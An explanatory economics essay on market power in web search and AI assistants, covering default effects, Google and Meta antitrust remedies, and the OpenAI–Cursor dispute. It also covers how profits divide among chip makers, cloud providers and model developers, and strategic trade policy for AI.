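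Google handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches. *Google's Chrome Antitrust Paradox* argues that Google benefits because most people never change a default. But people may also keep a default because they like it. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment to separate inertia from preference.

The researchers recruited 2,354 American desktop internet users and recorded their searches with a browser extension, from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. At the start, 96 percent of participants used Google for most of their searches. They were randomly assigned to a control group or one of three treatments.

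| Treatment | What the researchers did | How Google users responded |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked people to choose a default search engine and guided them through setting it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Switch bonus | Offered most people $10 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose again | 58% switched for $10, and 33% of those who switched kept Bing |
| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then gave no further instructions | 81% accepted; among them, Bing's share was 66% after a week and 46% after two months |

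Almost nobody in the active-choice group left Google, even though the researchers guided them through the change, so the effort of changing a setting was probably not what kept most people there. Most thought Google was better, but some of them had underestimated Bing. Using Bing raised people's ratings of its quality by 0.6 standard deviations. In the bonus group, 66 percent of those who chose to stay with Bing said it was better than they had expected.

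Inattention partly explains why people keep a default search engine. Among people whose default was changed to Bing and who kept using it, 38 percent said they preferred it, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. People can therefore stay with a default even when they would rather use something else.

Offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share of their searches to 31 percent, so many of them had only a weak preference for Google. Even an offer of $25 raised it only to 74 percent, leaving about a quarter of their searches with Google.

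Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate a model in which people switch only if they are paying attention and expect an improvement larger than the switching cost. They estimated that switching costs were negligible but that 34 percent of users were persistently inattentive. They then simulated several changes to the American desktop market:

- Removing switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality would raise Bing's share from 11 to 24 percent.
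- Asking Chrome users to choose a search engine when they install the browser would raise it by only 1.3 percentage points.
- Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points, but would leave users worse off by the equivalent of $73 each a year, because many strongly prefer Google.
- Making Bing the default and asking people to choose some time later would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

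The last option works better in the simulation because people try Bing before they choose. The simulations compare only Google and Bing, and the participants were better educated and richer than the average American. Microsoft supplied data from Bing. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google.

The experiment also tested whether people leave when results get worse. For some of those paid to use Bing, the browser extension reversed the order of the unpaid search results. These people rated the results less relevant, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points, which could have been chance, though the true fall could be as large as 9 points.

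The owner of a search engine can influence what people click by changing the order of results. *An engine not a camera* (2024) measured how often people clicked on Google's results in their usual order and after rearranging them. It uses the term "performative power" for a platform's ability to change its users' behaviour through its algorithms. Comparing clicks in this way measures influence directly, without defining a market or calculating shares.

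An owner could therefore move a favoured shop up the list and gain customers for it while losing few users. An assistant that recommends one pair of shoes may have even more influence than a search engine that lists ten, because the user doesn't see the alternatives.

### Assistants that remember their users

The negligible switching costs in the search experiment probably don't apply to an assistant that someone has used for years. A new search engine can answer most queries well without any information about the user. But an assistant with memory may have stored a list of the user's medicines, their children's names and a half-finished tax return, none of which a rival would have on the first day.

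Suppose a man needs five hours to teach a new assistant what the old one knows, and values his time at $15 an hour. Switching costs him $75. Suppose also that the new assistant's better answers are worth $3 to him every two weeks, which is close to the $3.20 that the median Chrome user in the search model would need to be paid to use Bing for two weeks. He would then need 50 weeks to recover the $75. If he could transfer the old assistant's memory in ten minutes, switching would cost him $2.50, and he would recover it in the first two weeks.

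The experiment also covered only desktop browsers, and Allcott and colleagues warn that switching costs could be higher on phones. A phone maker can let its own assistant read messages or open apps while denying rivals the same access. A user might then think a rival assistant is worse only because it has fewer permissions.

Inattention could last longer with an assistant that works in the background. People see their search engine every time they use it, but they may not think for months about an assistant that sorts their email and pays their bills. But many people already use more than one assistant, so fewer may misjudge rival assistants than Google users misjudged Bing.

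### Which assistants people use

The polling firm SSRS reported in March 2026 that 52 percent of Americans used AI platforms every week, according to Quartz. ChatGPT reached 36 percent of Americans, Google's Gemini 26 percent and Microsoft's Copilot 14 percent. Similarweb ranked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok among the top five AI sites in the United States. American companies thus controlled the leading consumer products, while Chinese models were gaining traffic from developers.

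If the three figures all refer to weekly use, they show that many people use more than one assistant. They add up to 76 percent, 24 points more than the share of Americans who use any assistant weekly. Someone who uses two of the three is counted one extra time, and someone who uses all three is counted two extra times. At least 12 percent of Americans, or almost a quarter of weekly users, must therefore use more than one. If nobody used all three, at least 46 percent of weekly users would have to use more than one.

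This overlap makes market share ambiguous. ChatGPT reached 69 percent of weekly AI users (36 of 52), but its share was 47 percent when the three assistants' users were added together (36 of 76). Neither number measures how much people rely on ChatGPT. In *AI's metrics question*, Evans calls weekly users a weak measure because a person who uses a product only once a week doesn't depend on it much.

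Evans also asks whether people will mostly use AI through general chatbots or inside other products. A guest who writes to Airbnb's agent may not count that as using AI when a pollster asks. If most use moves into shopping sites, phones and office software, chat apps' current market shares will be a poor guide to who controls the consumer product.

The survey provides some evidence that defaults alone don't determine which assistant people use. ChatGPT had more users than Microsoft's or Google's assistant, even though Microsoft owns Windows and Google owns Android and Chrome, so both can put their assistants in front of people who never looked for them. But the figures don't show how many of Gemini's users chose it and how many found it already on their phones.

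### Google's contracts and the Gemini app

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The case centred on Google paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. Those payments came to more than $26 billion a year, according to PBS's *Judge orders search shakeup in Google monopoly case*.

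Mehta's remedies also covered generative AI, because Google could have used similar contracts to promote Gemini. The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google* lists four kinds of agreement that Google can no longer make. As they apply to the Gemini app, Google may not:

- license another of its apps on condition that the phone maker installs or promotes Gemini
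- make payments for placing one of its apps depend on the placement of another
- make payments depend on keeping Gemini on a device for more than one year
- stop a partner from distributing a rival AI product at the same time

Google must also give certain competitors some of its search data. Mehta did not make Google sell Chrome, and he let it keep paying for default placement, according to the opinion reproduced by Picker (2025) in *Antitrust*. His final judgment of December 2025 requires Google to renegotiate default contracts for its search engine and AI app every year. That gives generative AI companies a regular chance to compete for those placements, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025).

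Google and phone makers share control over which assistant is the default on a new phone. Phone makers decide what appears on the phone, but they also want Google's apps and money. A rival such as OpenAI can still offer its assistant through an app store or a website, but it has a harder time winning a default position, such as the button that opens the assistant.

A yearly contest for the default position may not help a rival with less money. Suppose Google expects to earn $50 from each new user it gains as the default, and a rival expects to earn $20. Google can win by offering the phone maker $21 per user, even if users would slightly prefer the rival. Mehta's rules prevent Google from tying the offer to its other apps, but Google can still bid more.

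The dispute has moved to the appeals court. In July 2026 the government's lawyers asked the court to uphold the monopoly ruling but reverse the decision that let Google keep sharing search revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In October the states that also sued asked the court to ban Google from paying for default status on phones. They said Google would otherwise be free "to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). Google replied that it had earned its dominance (Koenig, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*, 2026).

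The court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). Meanwhile, preparations for sharing Google's data and search results with rivals have been delayed, and Mehta expressed concern about this at a hearing on 30 October 2026 (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

That delay may matter less for competition than it seems. Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate only from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, with little effect on market share, though they call this part of their work speculative. The rules on placing Gemini could matter more for AI assistants, because they determine which assistants people get to try.

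### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta owns WhatsApp and makes an assistant, Meta AI. Until January 2026, people could use other assistants inside WhatsApp because Meta let AI companies connect through the same software that airlines and shops use to answer customers. OpenAI said 50 million people used ChatGPT this way (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*).

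In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban rival general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp, starting on 15 January. Competition authorities in Italy and Brazil obtained exemptions for their countries. The European Commission opened an investigation in December and warned in February that it might act before the investigation ended. In March Meta offered to let rivals back in for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). In May Meta offered a month of free access (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*).

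On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before October. Its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) bases the order on a preliminary finding that Meta has been dominant in consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023 and was abusing this position. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or June 2029 at the latest. The Commission had not used such emergency powers since 2019.

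In this case, Meta controlled the bottleneck, which was access to WhatsApp's users. People can't easily leave WhatsApp if their friends and family use it, so a rival assistant can't take its users to another messaging app. But the excluded companies kept their own apps and websites, and Meta argued that WhatsApp was not a key channel for chatbots. That argument is stronger for ChatGPT, which is well known, than for smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke, which would find it harder to persuade people to install a new app.

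In its full decision, the Commission rejected Meta's argument and Meta's claim that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta also objected that OpenAI and other large companies would now get for free a service that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This is a fair point about who benefits, though free access also helps small rivals.

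Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?*, a legal analysis, explains why it mattered that Meta had previously allowed rivals on WhatsApp. Rivals that a dominant company has never given access generally have to show that they cannot compete without it. Regulators can find an abuse more easily when the company takes away access it once gave. This distinction protects companies that have built a business on a platform, but it could also make owners of new platforms reluctant to open them.

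ChatGPT was available on WhatsApp again by July (t3n, *ChatGPT zurück auf Whatsapp*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal the order, and the main investigation has no deadline.

### OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor

In the Cursor dispute, a model developer threatened to stop supplying models to a product's owner. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which already owned the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor. It proposed a cutoff date of 12 November and said it would not give Cursor any new models before then.

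OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, citing a broken contract at Twitter after Musk bought that company and his admission under oath that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, because Cursor competes with its own coding tool, Codex.

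OpenAI controlled access to its own models, but they were not much of a bottleneck for Cursor. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said those models served about 5 percent of user traffic. He also said that he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" and that the companies were trying to resolve the dispute. Programmers would still be able to use OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud.

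Cursor also had other models to offer. Anthropic promised more computing power for its Claude models in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. Cursor had its own Composer 2, and its new owner made the Grok models. The loss would matter more if OpenAI's next model were much better than all of these, since Cursor's customers might then move to Codex.

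SpaceX's purchase of Cursor could create a different risk of foreclosure. Claude handles a large share of Cursor's work, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that people expect Cursor to rely more on Grok. If SpaceX made Grok the default or charged more for Claude, Anthropic could lose users even if Claude's quality stayed the same. Anthropic could instead try to win those programmers over to its own coding tool.

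### Fast growth and easy switching

Critics of intervention argue that the market for assistants is too young and fast-moving for any company to control. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* makes this argument about search. The government sued Google in 2020, and by the time Judge Mehta chose remedies five years later, chatbots had become a new kind of competitor. Mehta wrote that such a market called for "humility." The threat from generative AI was a key reason he chose milder remedies, according to DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025).

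Evans points out that a new assistant needs no new device or telephone network, so it can reach people quickly. Many people already use two or more assistants, and asking a different one a single question takes almost no effort. Search engines improve by learning from what people click, which helps the market leader, but Evans doubts that chatbot makers can yet learn from their users in the same way. If they can't, having many users gives an assistant less of a lasting advantage.

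But fast growth shows only that people are joining the market, not that they can leave a product later. Nearly half of Americans did not use AI weekly in March 2026, and many may start with whatever their phone or messaging app offers. The search experiment suggests that some would then stick with that product through inattention, even if they would prefer a rival. Ribera also warned that markets can tip before an investigation ends, meaning that one company pulls so far ahead that rivals can no longer catch up.

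Meta's ban shows that a platform's owner can stop other companies from reaching customers through the platform, even while the market is growing. The ban gave Meta AI an advantage unrelated to the quality of its answers. The excluded companies could still reach people elsewhere, so Meta did not gain control of all assistants.

The market still looks open for single questions, because people can easily compare answers and change apps. It looks less open for assistants that remember years of a user's life or need a phone maker's permission to act. If fewer people used several assistants as memory improved, that would be an early sign that switching was getting harder, even if the leading app had gained no market share.

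## Who captures the profit, and whether it matters to a country

ChatGPT's huge audience has not made OpenAI profitable. In November 2026 the company told investors that about 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. In the third quarter, OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. Few ChatGPT users have paid Nvidia directly, but Nvidia kept 56 cents of every dollar of its revenue as profit.

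### Revenue, gross margin and profit

Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of goods sold, which is the direct cost of what the company delivered. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Operating profit also subtracts the costs of research, sales and administration. Net profit also reflects tax, interest, and gains or losses on investments and debts.

If a product sells for p and costs c to deliver, its gross margin is (p − c)/p. At a 75 percent margin, the price is four times the cost, so an accelerator that costs $10,000 to deliver sells for $40,000. With a 75 percent markup, which is a percentage of cost, it would sell for $17,500.

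Nvidia's accounts are close to this example. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Of every $100 in sales, about $25 paid for making the products and $56 was net profit.

A chip designer's cost of goods sold is mainly what it pays TSMC, the memory makers and the companies that assemble the hardware. A model developer's is mainly the computing power used to answer customers' requests. Training a new model counts as research, which gross margin excludes, so a developer can have a high gross margin and still lose money.

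| Company | Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Result | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | Net profit of $65.3 billion | Published by the company, unaudited |
| TSMC | 2025 | About $122 billion | 59.9% | Operating margin of 50.8% | Annual accounts |
| Amazon's cloud division | 2025 | $128.7 billion | Not published | Operating profit of $45.6 billion (35%) | Annual accounts |
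| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Not published | Operating loss of $0.6 billion | Share prospectus, unaudited |
| OpenAI | Third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | Not published | Adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion | Press reports of investor documents |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1 billion | Not published | Operating loss of $20.9 billion | Audited, but leaked |

The TSMC and Amazon figures come from the companies' 2025 results, so they are older than the others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that Anthropic's quarterly results are unaudited. OpenAI's figures are less certain still. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* says the Wall Street Journal took them from documents it had seen. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors,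 says the journalist Ed Zitron published OpenAI's 2025 accounts and the Financial Times verified them.

OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including this pay would bring the loss to about $13.5 billion. Anthropic made an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion. Its operating loss includes $2 billion of charges for matching donations, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

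Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs. For some sales of this kind, OpenAI records only its own share, here $80, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Anthropic therefore reports more revenue from such a sale, although both developers keep $80.

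Net profit is a poor measure of either company's business performance. Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, of which $21.9 billion was a change in the value of convertible notes and similar financing, according to the research firm Sacra. Such charges cost the company no cash, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026) explains that they grow when investors value the company more highly.

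Much of what the developers earn goes to companies lower in the stack. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, or 58 percent of its revenue. Sacra cautions that this figure includes training, so it doesn't give a gross margin. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026), a data company, estimated its gross margin for the second quarter at about 44 percent. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft close to half of its $34 billion in costs, more than OpenAI's entire revenue.

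If a cloud company spent $30 of every $58 it received from Anthropic on Nvidia hardware, Nvidia would make about $22 of gross profit on the $30.

### Scarcity and market power

A shortage can produce a 75 percent gross margin even when no seller has market power. Suppose each chip costs $10,000 to make, and buyers would take 100 chips at $40,000 each or 200 at $10,000 each, with demand rising evenly as the price falls.

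| Sellers | Most they can make | Chips sold | Price | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rivals | 100 | 100 | $40,000 | 75% |
| One company | 200 | 100 | $40,000 | 75% |
| Ten rivals | 200 | 200 | $10,000 | 0% |

If ten rivals can make a total of only 100 chips, they can sell them all at $40,000 because buyers bid the price up. A single company able to make 200 would choose to sell 100 at the same price, since selling more would lower the price too much. The two cases look the same until capacity increases. The ten rivals would then compete the price down to cost, while the single company would leave half its capacity idle.

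Nvidia currently seems more likely to be short of capacity than to be holding back output. Kress said demand exceeds supply. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and most of the latest quarter's increase was for memory. The company would have little reason to order so much if it wanted to keep chips scarce.

Nvidia keeps a large part of the profit from the shortage because many buyers prefer its chips and software to the alternatives. If ten designers had equally good chips, the same shortage would lead them to bid against each other for TSMC's production lines and SK Hynix's memory, and those suppliers would take most of the profit. Nvidia's advance orders may also leave less capacity for rivals, which would strengthen its position.

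Nvidia's suppliers are already taking a little more of its revenue. Nvidia forecasts that its gross margin will fall from about 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the quarter to January 2027, because component costs have risen on orders whose prices it has already agreed. It plans to raise prices in its next fiscal year, but expects its margin to recover only to 72 or 73 percent.

Kress avoided a direct answer when an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against cloud companies' own chips. Nvidia's margin after supply catches up with demand will be a better test. If it stays above 70 percent, scarcity can't be the main reason it is so high.

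The shortage also benefits anyone with spare machines to rent out. Anthropic needed more computing power quickly to meet customer demand, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. It blamed its return to an operating loss mainly on this spending. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported the loss alongside slower growth, so even the developer with the higher revenue had not secured a steady profit.

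### When models are interchangeable

Two models are interchangeable if customers don't care which one they use. Suppose each costs $1 per million tokens to run and sells for $3. If one developer cuts its price to $2.80, it wins the other's customers, and the other can win them back at $2.60. Each cut is worth making until the price is close to $1. At that price neither developer can recover what it spent on training.

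Training costs don't stop the price from falling, because the developer has already paid them. The developer is better off selling tokens at $1.10 than selling none, even if the model cost $2 billion to train. But the next model is harder to finance, because investors can see that the last one never earned its cost back.

Open-weight models are the closest real case, since many companies can run the same file. Demirer and colleagues found that in a typical week, hosts changed the prices of open models covering 10.5 percent of tokens, compared with 0.9 percent for closed models. Most closed models never changed price. Other companies that hosted a closed model usually charged the developer's price, probably because their contracts required it.

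Hosts charged different prices even for identical open models. Faster hosts tended to charge more, and 14 percent of hosts ran a model more than five times as fast as its slowest host. Customers also reacted less to price than the simple theory implies. Estimates by Demirer and colleagues suggest that if a host cut its price by 10 percent, its use would rise by only slightly more than 10 percent, so it would process more tokens for almost the same revenue.

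That estimate comes from daily price changes, and a customer who doesn't move on Tuesday may still move by next year. It does show that competition need not push prices all the way down to running cost in the short run. Several other things can keep them up:

- **Better answers.** A programmer may pay ten times as much for a model that finds the bug at the first attempt.
- **Trust and support.** A bank may pay more for a supplier that its lawyers have already approved.
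- **Switching costs.** Moving a well-tested product to another model takes engineers' time.
- **Scarce compute.** A developer that can't serve its existing customers gains little by attracting more with a lower price.

### Open models at a tenth of the price

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models in December 2025. Open models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed models with the same score on an index that combines eight tests of ability. The gap ranged from 85 to 91 percent, depending on which other factors, such as the model's age and developer, the calculation took into account.

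Most customers still chose closed models. Open models had 25 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025. According to the paper's introduction, their share stayed below 30 percent, but its detailed figures show the share rising to 45 percent in August before falling again. The researchers suggest that the test scores may miss important differences in ability, or that customers value open models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries and poorer support.

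That changed in 2026, at least on OpenRouter, where Chinese models, most of them open, grew to more than half of all tokens used. According to Jin, OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to gain market share. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra for routine work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two other models in its range. Prices of closed models were therefore less rigid than in 2025.

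If open models processed 60 percent of tokens at a tenth of the closed models' price, they would earn only 13 percent of the revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew about 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, even though much cheaper models were available. So far, many customers have kept paying for a model they consider better.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tracks prices for a given quality of language model. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that its price index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half every year. The number of developers making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47 over the same period. A model typically stayed among the best available for its price for only a few months.

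Customers don't always spend less when the price of a given quality of model falls. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because customers kept moving to better models. The OECD points out that AI agents also use many more tokens per task. If the price per token falls by 80 percent and an agent uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. Suppliers of computing power can therefore earn more even as each token gets cheaper.

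### Why a chip seller gains from cheap models

A customer who buys an AI service pays for both the model and the computing power it runs on. If two companies with market power supply them, each adds its own profit margin to the price. Economists call this double marginalization. The combined price is so high that the two companies together earn less than a single company selling both would.

Suppose the computing power for one unit of AI service costs a chip maker $20 to supply. Customers buy nothing at $100, and one more unit for each dollar the price falls below that. The developer selling the service has no running cost except what it pays the chip maker. Each company sets the price that earns it the most profit.

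| | Price of compute | Price to customers | Units sold | Chip maker's profit | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer with market power | $60 | $80 | 20 | $800 | $400 |
| Many interchangeable models | $60 | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $0 |

When competition between models removes the developer's $20 profit per unit, the chip maker sells twice as many units and doubles its profit without changing its price. Customers also gain, because the price they pay falls to $60. A single company that owned both the chips and the model would also charge $60 and would earn $1,600, compared with the $1,200 that two separate companies earn in total. This gives companies a legitimate reason to integrate vertically, even if some also want to shut out rivals.

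In a shortage, the chip maker gains by raising its price. If it can supply only 20 units, customers will still pay $80 for each. If models are interchangeable, the chip maker can raise its price from $60 to $80 and take the $400 that the developer used to earn.

Model developers, in turn, gain when chips become cheap, so OpenAI and Anthropic have a reason to welcome chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. *Chipping away at the myth of the indispensable company* (Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2026) argues that investors and officials underestimate this growing field of American rivals to Nvidia.

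The example leaves out training, which also needs chips. A developer with no profit has less money to train its next model, and Nvidia loses some of its largest orders. Anthropic alone has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure. Nvidia therefore benefits from cheap models only until they start to weaken the companies that buy its chips.

### The fight over open weights and the Hugging Face purchase

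The lobbying dispute over open-weight models in July 2026 divided companies roughly as this reasoning predicts. Nvidia and Microsoft supported open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly took the other side. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete with models that cost a tenth as much.

Microsoft is a less clear example. It rents out computing power and hosts open models on Azure, so cheap models bring it business. But it also owns a large stake in OpenAI and is that company's biggest supplier of computing power, so it would lose money if open models ruined OpenAI. Its position suggests that it expected its cloud gains to outweigh that loss, though it may simply have wanted to depend less on one developer.

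The companies could also have taken these positions for reasons other than profit. Because nobody can recall open weights after release, someone worried about misuse might oppose releasing them even if that position lost them money. OpenAI had released an open model in summer 2025. When a company's financial interest and its stated reasons both support the same policy, its lobbying is weak evidence of which one motivated it.

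Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the main website for publishing and downloading open models, is stronger evidence because Nvidia spent its own money on it. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the price was $12.93 billion and that Nvidia promised to keep the site open. At its latest rate of profit, Nvidia earns that amount in about 18 days. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026) reports that Nvidia presented the agreement as a way to make AI more open and accessible.

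If Nvidia mainly wants models to be cheap and plentiful, it will keep Hugging Face easy for everyone to use, because it would gain from each new model that someone runs on its chips. But owning the site also lets Nvidia favour its own products. It could make models run well on its chips months before they run well on AMD's or Google's. Hugging Face's support for rival chips over the next few years will therefore be a better sign of Nvidia's aims than the number of models it offers.

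### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of Nvidia's customers buy chips with money or credit that Nvidia provided, an arrangement called circular financing. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on Nvidia chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, and it owns shares worth $10 billion on paper. But it has received no outside money, and it has spent $2.5 billion making the chips.

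If the developer succeeds, Nvidia has bought valuable shares cheaply. If the developer fails, the shares become worthless and Nvidia has in effect given the chips away. Its real cost is then more than $2.5 billion if it could have sold the chips to another customer for cash, which is likely in a shortage.

Nvidia's holdings in other companies grew from roughly $7 billion to $99 billion, according to Sonnenfeld and Henriques. Nvidia also guaranteed up to $105 billion in leases for a data centre in Ohio that will serve OpenAI, and agreed to back as much as $125 billion of a $500 billion financing programme arranged with Wall Street firms. It later halved its initial commitment to OpenAI, and in late August 2026 it paused some of its credit support for cloud operators.

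Guarantees carry a different risk from shares, because Nvidia might have to pay in cash if OpenAI couldn't pay the rent in Ohio. The full $105 billion is more than Nvidia's net profit for a quarter. Tom's Hardware also lists $32 billion of agreements with smaller cloud companies, under which Nvidia earns part of the rent from the chips it sells them.

Nvidia's profits are real despite these deals. Of its $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the latest quarter, $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud companies, which have big businesses outside AI. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, where Nvidia's financing probably matters more. Nvidia has not said how much of its revenue depends on its own support.

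Customers who use AI eventually have to pay enough to cover the cost of the chips. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments falls due within 12 months. Four times its third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it can pay for a while, but it needs to keep growing quickly.

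Gertz and Kilcrease warn that circular deals may make AI markets more concentrated, because a supplier can choose which customers get both chips and credit. The deals also make one year's profits a doubtful measure of which layer will earn the most in the long run.

### The strategic trade argument

A country gains little by winning a competitive industry from its neighbours, because prices do little more than cover costs. James Brander and Barbara Spencer's *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (1985) showed that the result can differ in industries with so few companies that profits stay high. There, a government can sometimes use a subsidy to shift profits from a foreign company to a domestic one, and gain more than the subsidy costs.

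In a simpler example with invented numbers, one company in country A and one in country B each decide whether to build a new kind of chip for customers in other countries. The market is large enough for only one of them. The table gives each company's profit in billions of dollars.

| | B's company builds | B's company stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A's company builds** | A loses 10, B loses 10 | A earns 100, B earns 0 |
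| **A's company stays out** | A earns 0, B earns 100 | Both earn 0 |

Without help, neither company can be sure of winning, since each wants to build only if the other stays out. Suppose A's government promises its company $20 billion if it builds. That company then makes money whatever its rival does, so it builds, and B's company stays out to avoid a loss. A's company earns $120 billion, including the subsidy, and country A is $100 billion better off after subtracting the cost to taxpayers.

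In Brander and Spencer's own model, both companies are already producing, and each chooses how much to make. The subsidy lets the home company commit to a larger output. Its rival then cuts back, because a larger total would lower the price for both.

The result depends heavily on how companies compete. *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policy under Oligopoly* (Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman, 1986) showed that it reverses when companies compete by setting prices. A subsidy then leads the home company to cut its price, the foreign company cuts its price in response, and customers abroad get much of the benefit. The best policy is then an export tax.

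Chips fit Brander and Spencer's version better than models do. Chip companies book factory capacity and memory years ahead, and Nvidia earns very high profits. Model developers can change their prices overnight, and OpenAI is cutting prices while losing money. A government that subsidised a model developer might mostly be lowering prices for users in other countries.

The argument is also weaker for the country that already leads. Nvidia is profitable and doesn't need a subsidy to enter the market, so a US subsidy might change little. A government whose company is still catching up has more to gain if the subsidy works, but it also runs a greater risk of backing a company that never catches up.

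Retaliation can remove the gain. If B's government also offers $20 billion, both companies build. Each company earns $10 billion including the subsidy, but each country is $10 billion worse off after paying for it. The United States and China are competing for the same markets, and each has already retaliated against the other's trade measures.

### How much of the profit reaches citizens

When a country's company wins a market, the country's citizens don't receive all of the profit. Suppose a company earns $100 before tax, pays 21 percent in tax at home, and foreigners own 40 percent of its shares. The government receives $21 and domestic shareholders get $47.40, so $68.40 stays in the country. The other $31.60 belongs to foreign shareholders. If the company can report some of its profit in a low-tax country, its home government receives less.

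Foreign investors own most of TSMC's shares, so Taiwan keeps less of the company's profit than one might expect from its dominance in chipmaking. Taiwan still has the factories, the engineers' wages and the political importance of making chips others need. The benefits are also spread unevenly within a country, because richer households own most shares.

Profit also helps a country if companies reinvest it there. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks in its latest quarter, or 43 percent of its net profit. It forecasts operating expenses, including research, of about $11 billion for the following quarter. Shareholders may invest their payouts in other American companies, spend them, or invest them abroad.

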